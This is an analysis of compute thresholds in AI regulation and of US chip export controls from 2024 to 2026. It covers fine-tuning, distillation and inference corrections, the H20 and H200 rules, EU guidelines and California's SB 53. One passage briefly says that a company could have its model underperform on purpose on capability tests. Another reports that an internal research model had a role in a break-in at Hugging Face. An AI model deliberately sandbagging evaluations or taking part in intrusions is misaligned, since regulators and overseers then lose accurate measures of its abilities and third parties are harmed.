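Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount of inference compute can replace about a hundredfold increase in training compute. In mathematics and coding, 100,000 to a million times as much inference compute can replace a 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in training compute. For most other tasks, the gains level off much earlier.

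| Technique | Estimated saving | Proposed American rule | Proposed EU rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | New abilities above about 15% extra compute | Count it above 15% | None; already cumulative |
| Model reuse | Up to tenfold | Threshold of 10^25 | Threshold of 10^24 |
| Model expansion | 20–76% | Threshold of 5 × 10^25, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious | Threshold of 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious |
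| Extra inference | About a hundredfold | Add the equivalent training compute | Add the equivalent training compute |

Their second proposal for dealing with reuse would cover any student model whose teacher was above the threshold. This would catch a developer that trained a large model, kept it secret and sold only a smaller model distilled from it.

### Counting a distilled model

Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold, and then distils it into a smaller student with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

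| Method of counting | Teacher (9 × 10^24) | Student (2 × 10^24) |
|---|---|---|
| Each model on its own, threshold 10^25 | Below | Below |
| Tenfold correction, threshold 10^24 for reused models | Below | Above |
| 2.5-fold correction, threshold 4 × 10^24 for reused models | Below | Below |
| Teacher's and student's compute added together | Below | Above (1.1 × 10^25) |

Without a correction, the developer has no duties for either model. The EU recital might count the compute the teacher used to generate examples for the student, since those examples are synthetic data. By the same rules of thumb, this compute would be about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP even if the teacher generated all the student's training text, so the total would still be far below 10^25.

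With the tenfold correction, the student is presumed to pose systemic risk but the teacher is not, even though a distilled student usually performs no better than its teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to treat equally capable models equally, but their correction does the opposite here because they used the largest saving they thought likely as the general rule. Any saving below fivefold would leave the student under the threshold, and their own chart of distillation results shows the best students matching ordinary models with 60% less compute, a saving of only 2.5 times.

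Their alternative rule would not cover this student either, because the teacher was trained with less than 10^25 operations. It would work well where a company hides a large teacher, and regulators would not have to estimate savings. But it could also cover small teams whose models learn from somebody else's. Six people built Orca, which learned from OpenAI's models.

### What the corrections would add to the rules

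Every correction turns a research finding that is still changing into a legal number. The 15% for fine-tuning is the smallest improvement distinguishable from noise in one study of pre-training, the main training run. It does not mark the point where a model becomes dangerous, and fine-tuning on well-chosen data can achieve much more with less compute. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a method that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its original compute.

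The 15% limit also creates a new cutoff that developers could aim just below, as banks aimed for 364 days. If a model was trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tuning it with 16% more would bring the total to 1.04 × 10^26, above the American threshold. Fine-tuning it with 14% more would bring the total to 1.03 × 10^26, also above the threshold, but the fine-tuning would not count, so the model would stay outside the rule.

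The reuse rule needs a definition of reuse. Developers often include some text generated by older models in their training data. If the threshold fell tenfold whenever such text made up 1% of the data, the rule would cover many models whose developers had saved almost no compute. Regulators would therefore need to set a minimum share of such text and have a way to check it.

The inference correction is the hardest to apply, because customers may decide how long a finished model runs on a question. The same model could be above the threshold for a customer who pays for 1,000 attempts and below it for one who pays for a single answer. The conversion is also easy to get wrong. Pistillo and Villalobos, in their example, describe an increase from 10^11 to 10^15 operations as three factors of ten, when it is four.

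The corrections include no rule for a developer that uses several techniques. Multiplying them would lower the American threshold tenfold for distillation, twofold for expansion and a hundredfold for inference, to 5 × 10^22 operations. Hundreds of models exceed that. The savings probably overlap, so multiplying overstates the effect, but a regulator would have to work out by how much and add a clause to say so.

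There is still a reasonable case for some correction. Fewer than 20 organisations had trained a model above 10^25 and fewer than 40 above 10^24, so even a tenfold lower threshold would have covered few companies at first. By January 2025 there was no public evidence that any developer had used these techniques to escape regulation. Developers had little reason to do so, because no known model exceeded the American threshold and the EU's duties for developers did not apply until August 2025. Writing all four corrections into law then would have added a lot of text to prevent avoidance that nobody had yet seen.

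### Hooker's critique and the first filter

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then ran the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued that compute is a poor measure of risk because the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes quickly. Small models released in 2024 outperformed much larger ones from a year earlier. Better data, fine-tuning and longer reasoning improve a model while adding little or nothing to its measured training compute. She also thought governments overestimated how well anyone can predict which skills appear at which scale. If governments kept thresholds, she wanted them to be adjusted as the field changed and used alongside other measures of risk. Cohere builds AI models and had an interest in the outcome, but most of these claims can be checked against published results.

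Heim and Koessler defended thresholds as a first filter by comparing them with American environmental rules, under which officials check whether a pollutant exceeds a set concentration before they carry out a full risk assessment. They mainly argued that the alternatives are worse. A company can choose easy capability tests or have its model underperform on purpose. Another alternative is effective compute, which adjusts the count for better algorithms, but researchers do not agree on how to measure it, and outsiders could not check it without seeing company secrets. These are also good objections to Pistillo and Villalobos's corrections, which are a rough version of effective compute.

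The defence works better for the EU's threshold of 10^25 than for the American one of 10^26. A first filter should be low enough to catch nearly every model that deserves a closer look. Heim and Koessler describe 10^25 as reaching models at the frontier of the time and 10^26 as reaching only models beyond it. Because no existing model exceeded the American threshold, it was useful as advance warning but could not pick out the riskier models already in use. The EU could also designate a model that fell below its threshold, which partly answers Hooker's objection if the Commission finds out about the model.

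The two sides disagreed most sharply about what happens after pre-training. Heim and Koessler wanted to leave that compute out of the count because it was usually about 1% of the total and nobody could measure it again for every modified version. They acknowledged that later improvements could help a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, and suggested that regulators add a safety margin of about tenfold to allow for this. But they did not expect such improvements to move a model ahead by several generations, and they thought any weakening of the link between compute and risk would be gradual.

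### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models like this combine two of the techniques on Pistillo and Villalobos's list, extra training after pre-training and much greater use of inference.

DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 by further training its earlier model, V3. V3 solved 39% of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition for school students, and R1 solved 80%, about the same as o1. DeepSeek later reported that the extra training cost $294,000, about 5% of the $5.6 million it had reported for V3. Outside estimates put V3's training at roughly 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so R1 stays well below the EU threshold even if every operation counts. The 15% rule would not have counted the extra training, although it doubled the model's score. The inference correction might have accounted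 for it, but only if regulators had first decided how long a normal answer is.

Some developers have since used far more compute after pre-training. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it indicated that it had used about as much compute on reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind reasoning models, as on pre-training. Counting only pre-training, as Heim and Koessler advised, would miss about half of that total. Their advice therefore looks out of date for the largest models, and the EU's cumulative wording has held up better.

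The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) that the effect depends on where developers use the extra inference. If they use it mainly to answer customers, training thresholds lose much of their value, because a model that looked safe when its developer tested it could become more capable as users use more compute on each answer. If they use it mainly inside the company to train better models, it adds to the training total, so a cumulative threshold can still work. R1 fits neither case neatly, because its extra training took little compute and it uses more compute per answer.

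A compute threshold can still catch the first company to reach a new ability, because getting there first usually takes a lot of compute. OpenAI has not published o1's training compute, but it was probably above 10^25 FLOP. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, about four months after the preview of o1, so in this case a threshold could have given only a short warning.

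## Chip rules spread and partly reverse, 2024 to January 2026

While legislators argued over thresholds for models, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its rules on chips. Between 2 December 2024 and 16 January 2025 it issued three large rules covering memory, chip factories and sales to almost every country. The Trump administration dropped the broadest of them in May 2025. It also stopped Nvidia from selling the H20 to China, allowed the sales again three months later, and in January 2026 created a way to sell China a much faster chip.

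### How the H20 fitted the 2023 limits

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after the October 2023 rule. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* gives its speed as 296 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 148 trillion at 16 bits. Either figure gives a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | 989 | 148 |
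| TPP | 15,824 | 2,368 |
| Logic area (square millimetres) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Links to other chips (GB/s) | 900 | 900 |
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 96 |
| Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | 3,350 | 4,000 |
| Status for China under the 2023 limits | Licence | Free |

The 2023 rule let sellers ship a data-centre chip freely if its TPP was between 1,600 and 2,400 and its density was below 3.2. The H20's TPP was 32 points under the upper limit, and at 2,400 the chip would have been in the notice tier. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, wrote that Nvidia was "perfectly straddling the line" on both measures.

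BIS had expected the density limit to make designers spread the work over more silicon, at extra cost. Nvidia did this with silicon it was already producing. According to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024), the H20 uses the same die, or piece of silicon, as the H100. Wccftech reports that only 78 of the die's 144 blocks of cores are active. That is 41% fewer than in the H100, but the H20 is 85% slower at 16-bit calculations, so Nvidia must also have limited what each block can do. The inactive blocks still count toward the die's area, which is why the density fell so far.

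The 2023 rule did not limit memory, and the H20's memory was better than the H100's. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, matters most when a finished model is answering questions. To write one token with a model of 70 billion one-byte parameters, a chip reads all 70 gigabytes and performs about 140 billion operations. The H20 takes 17.5 milliseconds to read the data and about half a millisecond to do the arithmetic. The H100 does the arithmetic faster but takes 20.9 milliseconds to read the data. In this example the H20 writes 19% more text per second, close to SemiAnalysis's estimate of over 20%.

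With these figures, the H100 regains its lead at about 45 simultaneous users, because a chip reads the model from memory once for all of them but does more arithmetic for each additional user. The H20 was therefore a weak chip for training and a good one for answering questions. Nvidia started selling it a few months before OpenAI's o1 made long answers much more valuable.

### Memory sold separately

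Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's chips could also design their own if they could get high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory that sit beside the processor in an AI chip. The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted processors but did little about memory, according to *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* by CSIS, a Washington research centre. It cites an estimate that HBM makes up about half the manufacturing cost of an Nvidia AI chip. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominated the HBM market, and Huawei bought mainly from Samsung.

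In December 2024 BIS began requiring a licence to send HBM to China and other arms-embargoed countries, including HBM that foreign factories make with American tools. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) sets the limit at a "memory bandwidth density" (bandwidth divided by area) of 2 GB/s per square millimetre, which every HBM stack then in production exceeded.

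BIS chose density for the same reason it had for processors. A manufacturer could get under a limit on bandwidth alone by splitting a stack in two, but each half would have the same density.

Sellers could use a licence exception for stacks with a density below 3.3, which in practice meant HBM2, a type of memory dating from 2016. They had to sell directly to the company designing the finished chip and ship directly to the plant that would package it, and the finished chip could not exceed the processor limits. If the packaging plant did not belong to an American or allied company, it had to return the finished chips to the seller, which counted the stacks inside. If more than 1% of the stacks were missing, the seller had to investigate and, if it found no explanation, report to BIS within 60 days. BIS expected ten such reports a year.

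This closed a loophole that had let Chinese designers lawfully import the part they needed to replace forbidden chips. The change seems to have had some effect. Nine months later, *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) identified memory as the bottleneck in Huawei's AI chip production.

But the new control did not cover memory already mounted beside a processor, because BIS thought its limits on finished chips were sufficient. The H20 was below those limits, so a Chinese company that could not buy HBM3 stacks could still buy 96 GB of HBM3 attached to an H20.

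BIS also revised its definition of advanced memory, which it uses to decide which Chinese factories may receive American equipment. The 2022 definition depended on the spacing between a chip's features, but factories could fit more memory into the same area without changing the spacing, by redesigning the cells or stacking them in layers. In December 2024 BIS switched to limits on the area of each cell and the amount of memory per square millimetre. It changed both limits in January 2025 because it had taken them from a theoretical industry roadmap and they missed some of the memory it wanted to cover. It lowered the density limit from 0.288 to 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre and corrected a note that measured density in gigabytes, a unit eight times larger.

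Companies also found ways around the equipment rules. Industry sources told CSIS that Chinese chipmakers had used shell companies to buy American machines, and American toolmakers had expanded production abroad to keep supplying China. BIS extended some controls to foreign machines containing even one chip made with American tools, which CSIS thought could in principle reach every maker of such equipment in the world. In the December rule, BIS also told sellers to be suspicious if a factory making older chips was physically connected to one making advanced chips, because each building had counted as a separate facility. BIS acknowledged in the same rule that "calibrated controls by their nature tend to be more complex than broader controls".

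### Factories that had to trust their customers

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a die made by TSMC. Huawei had been unable to order from TSMC legally since 2020. TSMC had made matching dies for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which it then stopped supplying. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. The case showed a weakness in relying on customers to describe their own chips.

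Since 2023 BIS had relied on a warning to factories about chips with at least 50 billion transistors. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why that failed. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order dies just below that count and have another company combine them into a larger product. Contracts could also stop a factory from examining the design file.

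The January 2025 rule reversed the burden of proof. If a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, uses a 16- or 14-nanometre process or a newer one, BIS presumes that the resulting processor is a data-centre chip in the strictest class. The foundry or the packaging company then needs a licence unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways:

1. The designer is on an approved list, or has its headquarters in Taiwan or an allied country and gives the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The first list had 33 companies, including Nvidia, Apple, Boeing and the payments firm Block.
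2. The foundry packages the chip itself, outside China and other arms-embargoed countries, and attests that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. A packaging company on a second approved list, which began with 24 names, attests to the same thing.

For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion transistors in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. BIS built these increases into the rule so that ordinary chips would not fall under the presumption as their transistor counts grew.

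A foundry can estimate a die's transistor count without seeing the design by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors the foundry's process fits into each square millimetre. At 90 million per square millimetre, the estimate is 27 billion for a 300-square-millimetre die and 36 billion for a 400-square-millimetre die. The larger die would not have raised a red flag under the 2023 guidance. Two of the smaller dies in one package total 54 billion, so dividing a chip into smaller dies no longer avoids the rule.

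The rule was a well-designed patch against evasion because it replaced a number that only the customer knew with one that the manufacturer can check. It burdens honest designers who are not on the lists, particularly Chinese ones making large chips for other purposes, and BIS has to keep the lists current. Designers in allied countries could rely on their location only until 13 April 2026. They then had to apply for approval, and an application protected them for 180 days. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced the rule together with penalties for named companies in China and Singapore, including Sophgo.

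### The AI Diffusion Rule

Days earlier, BIS had issued its most ambitious rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which cited credible reports that Chinese companies were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries in countries where sellers needed no licence. BIS was also concerned that earlier rules had dealt with small quantities of chips reaching a few countries, but not with clusters big enough to train the most advanced models in countries where someone might divert the chips or steal the models.

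The rule required a licence to send chips in the strictest class anywhere in the world, with exceptions that depended on the destination. Buyers in 18 allied countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could mostly keep buying as before if they certified that they would meet certain conditions. Arms-embargoed countries and Macau still faced a near-ban. Everyone else, including India, Poland and Israel, faced limits on total computing power.

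| Limit for the middle group | TPP | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| One buyer per year, without a licence | 26.9 million | 1,700 H100s |
| One country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 H100s |
| One country that gave the US security assurances | Up to 1,580 million | 100,000 H100s |
| One approved company in one country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 H100s |
| One approved company in one country, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 H100s |

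An approved company could eventually have more than six times as much computing power as the rest of its country. BIS intended this, to get large buyers to accept its security conditions in return for approval. BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains that an ordinary company's chips counted against its country's allocation, while an approved company's chips counted only against the company's own allocation. Large American cloud companies could get a single approval for data centres around the world if they kept at least half their AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country.

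BIS set the company allocations about a year behind its estimate of the clusters that developers would need for the largest models. The country limit was looser than it looked. A country that put its whole allocation in one cluster of 50,000 H100s could have performed 10^26 operations in 23 days at full speed, enough time to train a model above the former American reporting threshold if the run went slightly longer. Buyers could also have split purchases under the yearly exemption, because BIS planned to count only licensed chips towards the country limit. Thirty buyers using their full allowance would together exceed that limit.

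BIS also controlled model weights for the first time, because anyone who steals them can copy a finished model instantly. Developers needed a licence to export the weights of an unpublished model trained with 10^26 operations or more. BIS chose that figure because developers had already stored the weights of smaller models around the world. A separate clause would have raised the limit automatically as published models improved. The exemption for published models also covered fine-tuned versions, provided the fine-tuning used no more than 2 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the total, whichever was higher. This test combined the percentage and the fixed limit that SB 1047's drafters had tried in turn. BIS did not count computing used to collect and prepare training data, while the EU recital counts the generation of synthetic data, so one model could have had two different totals.

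The Diffusion Rule's provisions on foreign subsidiaries addressed a loophole, but most of the rule was a change of policy. Its limits on how many chips Poland could buy, for example, were not a response to any loophole.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to replace it. It said the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Because of the decision, nobody learned whether the rule's limits would have worked. The decision also reopened the gap for foreign subsidiaries, although the text of the rule stayed in the regulations.

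The Diffusion Rule remained in force but unenforced, so companies had to read the regulations alongside an announcement that contradicted them, and officials could have resumed enforcement without writing anything new. The foundry rule had relied on the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement and amended two of its exceptions. Once BIS stopped enforcing that requirement, it was unclear how far the foundry presumption still applied outside the countries covered in 2023.

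### The letter about the H20

In April 2025 the government closed the gap that had allowed H20 exports, without amending any rule. According to an Nvidia securities filing, officials told the company on 9 April that it needed a licence to send the H20 to China, other arms-embargoed countries or companies with a parent in any of these countries. The requirement also covered any other chip matching the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". Officials cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

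Export lawyers call this an "is-informed" letter. The regulations let BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular product or customer if BIS sees an unacceptable risk of a forbidden use. Officials can give the notice orally and confirm it in writing within two working days. They do not have to publish it, invite comments or allow time to adjust, and it binds only the company that receives it. BIS had used this power in August 2022 to stop Nvidia's A100 and H100 sales to China, about six weeks before the first chip rule. In January 2025 the foundry rule confirmed that BIS could also send such notices about foreign-made products.

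Unlike the published rules, a letter gives buyers no time to stockpile. The letter's vague wording also made it harder to design around. A designer who knows the limit is 2,400 can aim for 2,368, but can't aim just below a "combination" of two bandwidths without knowing how officials will combine them. In this respect the letter worked more like the anti-avoidance standards in tax law than like BIS's numerical limits.

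The secrecy is a serious drawback. Outsiders learned of the H20 letter because Nvidia's shareholders were entitled to know about the losses. A private company might have told nobody, and its competitors could have gone on selling similar chips, unaware that BIS objected. Fortune (2025) reports that the restrictions also covered AMD's MI308. Letters can also affect published law. The foundry rule preserved exemptions BIS had granted the year before to companies bound by some of these letters, but a reader of the regulations could not tell who had those exemptions or for which products.

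Sudden action is also expensive for a company with a product made for one market. Nvidia first expected a charge of $5.5 billion for unsold chips and purchase commitments, which Nvidia (2025) later put at $4.5 billion. The company sold $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the same quarter, which suggests how much the gap in the rules mattered. The letter took effect at once, but officials had allowed H20 sales for about a year before sending it.

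The H20 letter acted as a patch, though BIS did not change the text of its rules. The August 2022 letter had been a stopgap until BIS published a general rule. BIS published no such rule for the H20, and in July 2025 the government said it would grant licences after all. Fortune (2025) describes this reversal as part of a truce in the trade war with China. In August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. The H20's memory speed had not changed since April, so the reversal was a change of policy. The reversal had little immediate effect because Chinese officials were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

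### Case-by-case review from January 2026

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the money. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on publication on 15 January, without public comment. Sellers still needed a licence, but BIS would now review applications case by case instead of presuming denial. To qualify for this review, a chip needed a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

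| | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for case-by-case review | 21,000 | 6,500 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 |
| AMD MI325X | About 20,900 | 6,000 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 |

The rule names the H200 and the MI325X as examples, and BIS appears to have set the limits to fit them. The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, while Nvidia would have room for a chip a third faster than the H200. The H200 has the same processor as the H100 but better memory. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, calculated that the H200 exceeded the existing TPP thresholds almost tenfold. That is correct for the lowest threshold, 1,600, which applies to dense chips, but the H200's TPP is 3.3 times the main limit of 4,800.

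Applicants also had to meet conditions on testing, volume and customers. Before export, an independent laboratory headquartered in the United States had to test the chips in the country, though it could test a sample from each batch. Only chips shipped from the United States qualified, so chips made in Taiwan had to pass through the country first, which let the government collect its share of the money through a 25% tariff when they arrived. The Chinese buyer had to screen its own customers so that forbidden users could not reach the chips remotely. The seller had to list any remote users from China and seven other countries, including Russia and Iran.

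The volume condition limited shipments of each product to China to half the number of units the seller had shipped to American customers. It was meant to protect supply in the United States, and sellers also had to certify that exports would not delay American orders or take factory capacity from them. The condition had the useful side effect of excluding chips designed only for China, because they have no American sales. Nvidia therefore could not use this route for another chip like the A800 or H20, or for the B30A, a cut-down version of its newer Blackwell chip that, according to IFP, President Trump had refused to let China have. BIS also restricted the route to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule, which stops companies from designing new products to fit just below the limits.

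The condition limits quantity only loosely. If Nvidia had sold 200,000 H200s in the United States, it could apply to send 100,000 to China. Under the Diffusion Rule, a middle-group country without security assurances would have had an allocation equivalent to 50,000 H200s over three years. But BIS could still refuse any application, so the total depended on decisions it makes in private.

BIS said the change would support American leadership in AI. It was a change of policy, since BIS kept the 2023 limits and changed only how it would treat licence applications. It also added safeguards against redesign that the earlier rules lacked. Supporters could call it a technical update because Nvidia's Blackwell generation had overtaken the H200, but IFP noted that some of the largest American AI data centres still ran on H200s and H100s.

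BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when refusal is not the norm. It estimated that these would take 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or 17 minutes each, although an applicant has to supply sales figures, evidence about factory capacity, a list of remote users and a description of the customer's security. BIS put the new policy in a paragraph of the regulations that came from the Diffusion Rule, so it was amending a year-old rule that it had promised not to enforce.

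## Model thresholds and reporting duties, 2025 to 2026

While the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was reversing parts of its chip rules, the EU, California and New York were settling details that the first thresholds for AI models had left open. By contrast, the US government began reviewing new models under a secret test in June 2026.

### What counts towards the EU threshold

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published two weeks earlier, explain in more than 30 pages which models and companies the duties cover. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

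The Act's definition of a general-purpose model includes no measurable threshold, so the Commission added a rough size test. It normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions. For example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP only to transcribe speech is outside the rules. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the draft had set the threshold at 10^22. The Commission raised it after deciding that the smallest models on its reference list, which academics and non-profits had trained for research, were not typical of what the Act should cover. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted at least 201 models above the new threshold, and possibly 126 more.

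Duties for models with "systemic risk" start at 10^25 FLOP of cumulative compute. The Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute used to generate all 100. If it merges existing models or starts from one, it must count the compute that trained them. It can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, reward models (which score a model's answers during training), and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

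These answers close the gap for two of the four techniques in Pistillo and Villalobos's catalogue, because fine-tuning and model expansion now count in full. Distillation and extra inference are still gaps. The developer must now count the compute used to generate a teacher's text for its student, but the student in the earlier example still falls far below the threshold. The compute used to train the teacher is excluded, which is fair when the teacher is somebody else's, because the developer often cannot know the figure. But the exclusion also covers a company that distils its own large model and knows the figure exactly.

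The Commission also excluded synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing its synthetic data, although competitors could then use it too.

The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its bit length, whereas BIS's measure for chips takes bit length into account. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer that honestly calculates its total as just under 10^25 operations could have used almost 1.3 × 10^25.

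### Notifying the Commission and contesting its view

A developer must estimate a model's total training compute before the main training run starts. If the estimate exceeds 10^25 floating-point operations, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was calculated. If the estimate is lower, the developer must keep tracking the total for as long as the model is in use. The Commission treats everything the developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model, so releasing an update under a new name does not reset the count.

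A developer whose model is above the compute threshold can argue that the model does not belong in the class. The Act reserves the class for models whose capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models", and the Commission reads this as a moving standard. As the best models improve, a model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP has a stronger case for release from the class, even if the threshold stays the same. The developer must supply the evidence, such as benchmark results, and cannot argue that its safety measures have removed the risk. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. If it succeeds, it must notify the Commission again when the facts change substantially.

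This is a sensible way to handle a threshold that becomes outdated, because each decision concerns one model and adds no text to the law. But it only works for models above the threshold.

### Modifying somebody else's model

The draft guidelines used a separate, fixed compute threshold to decide when a company that retrains another developer's model takes on a developer's duties. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General Purpose AI Guidelines* puts that threshold at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the final version, the company normally takes on those duties if its modification uses more than a third of the compute that trained the original model. The Commission preferred a proportion because training on the same amount of data takes more compute for a larger model. California's SB 1047 had changed in the opposite direction, from a percentage to a fixed amount.

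If the company does not know how much compute was used to train the original model and cannot estimate it, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. Suppose a medical software company downloads an open model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and fine-tunes it with 8 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost around $6 million at the price Heim and Koessler used. The first two rows show the result.

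| Original model | Does the company know the figure? | Compute added | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | Yes | 8 × 10^24 | 10^25 | No new duties |
| 3 × 10^25 | No | 8 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^24 | Must notify, with systemic-risk duties |
| 8 × 10^24 | Yes | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^24 | No new duties |

Fine-tuning the same model in the same way has opposite results depending on whether the original developer disclosed its compute. The company in the second row therefore has a reason to press the original developer for the figure, which may be a useful side effect.

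In the third row, the finished model's total compute of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, but neither company has systemic-risk duties. The original developer stayed below 10^25, and the modifier used less than a third of the original model's compute. This gap can arise whenever the original took between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25. The one-third limit is only indicative, so the Commission could depart from it. The gap was also theoretical in 2025. Pinsent Masons reported that the AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, knew of no modification that year big enough to bring systemic-risk duties.

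### The EU leaves the number alone

The Commission has faced pressure to use its power to change the 10^25 figure. According to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (2025), France and Germany wanted it raised to spare their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note in February listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. But Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported in April that the Commission had still not committed to a change, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

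The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists the main changes, including a delay to 2027 and 2028 for many "high-risk" AI systems, a category that covers uses such as education. DLA Piper notes that the rules for general-purpose models stay in place. The law also simplified supervision by making the AI Office the sole supervisor of AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*.

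The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand information, test models, order a company to withdraw one and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A threshold that catches more models every month burdens a team this small, even if each company's paperwork is modest.

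Models that a company never releases are a harder case. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the largest confirmed role in a July 2026 break-in at the website Hugging Face. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that such models may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines partly support this, because they count a model as on the market if a company uses it in internal processes essential to a product it sells. That wording might not cover a model used only for research.

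### California's second attempt

Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. The new law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. The definitions below come from the enacted text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

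| Clause | SB 1047 (final text, 2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute test | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Money test | Training compute cost over $100m | Revenue over $500m, for the heavier duties only |
| Developer's own later training | Separate limits of 3 × 10^25 and $10m | Added to the total, including reinforcement learning |
| Copies that others modify | Original developer had duties for many of them | Modifier has duties only if it uses 10^26 itself |
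| Harm at issue | Mass casualties or $500m of damage | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn of damage |
| Main duties | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly outside audit | Published safety framework and reports |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |

SB 53 solves the fine-tuning problem that took SB 1047's drafters three attempts, mostly by dropping the original developer's duties for modified copies, so its drafters needed only one sentence on which compute counts toward the threshold. A person who spends $1,000 removing the safeguards from an open model has no duties under SB 53, and the original developer has few that concern that copy.

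California's definition also has the same gap as the EU's modification test. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25, the total exceeds the 10^26 limit, but neither company has used that much itself. Unlike the EU, California does not mention synthetic data, so a developer's total could be lower under California's rules than under the EU's.

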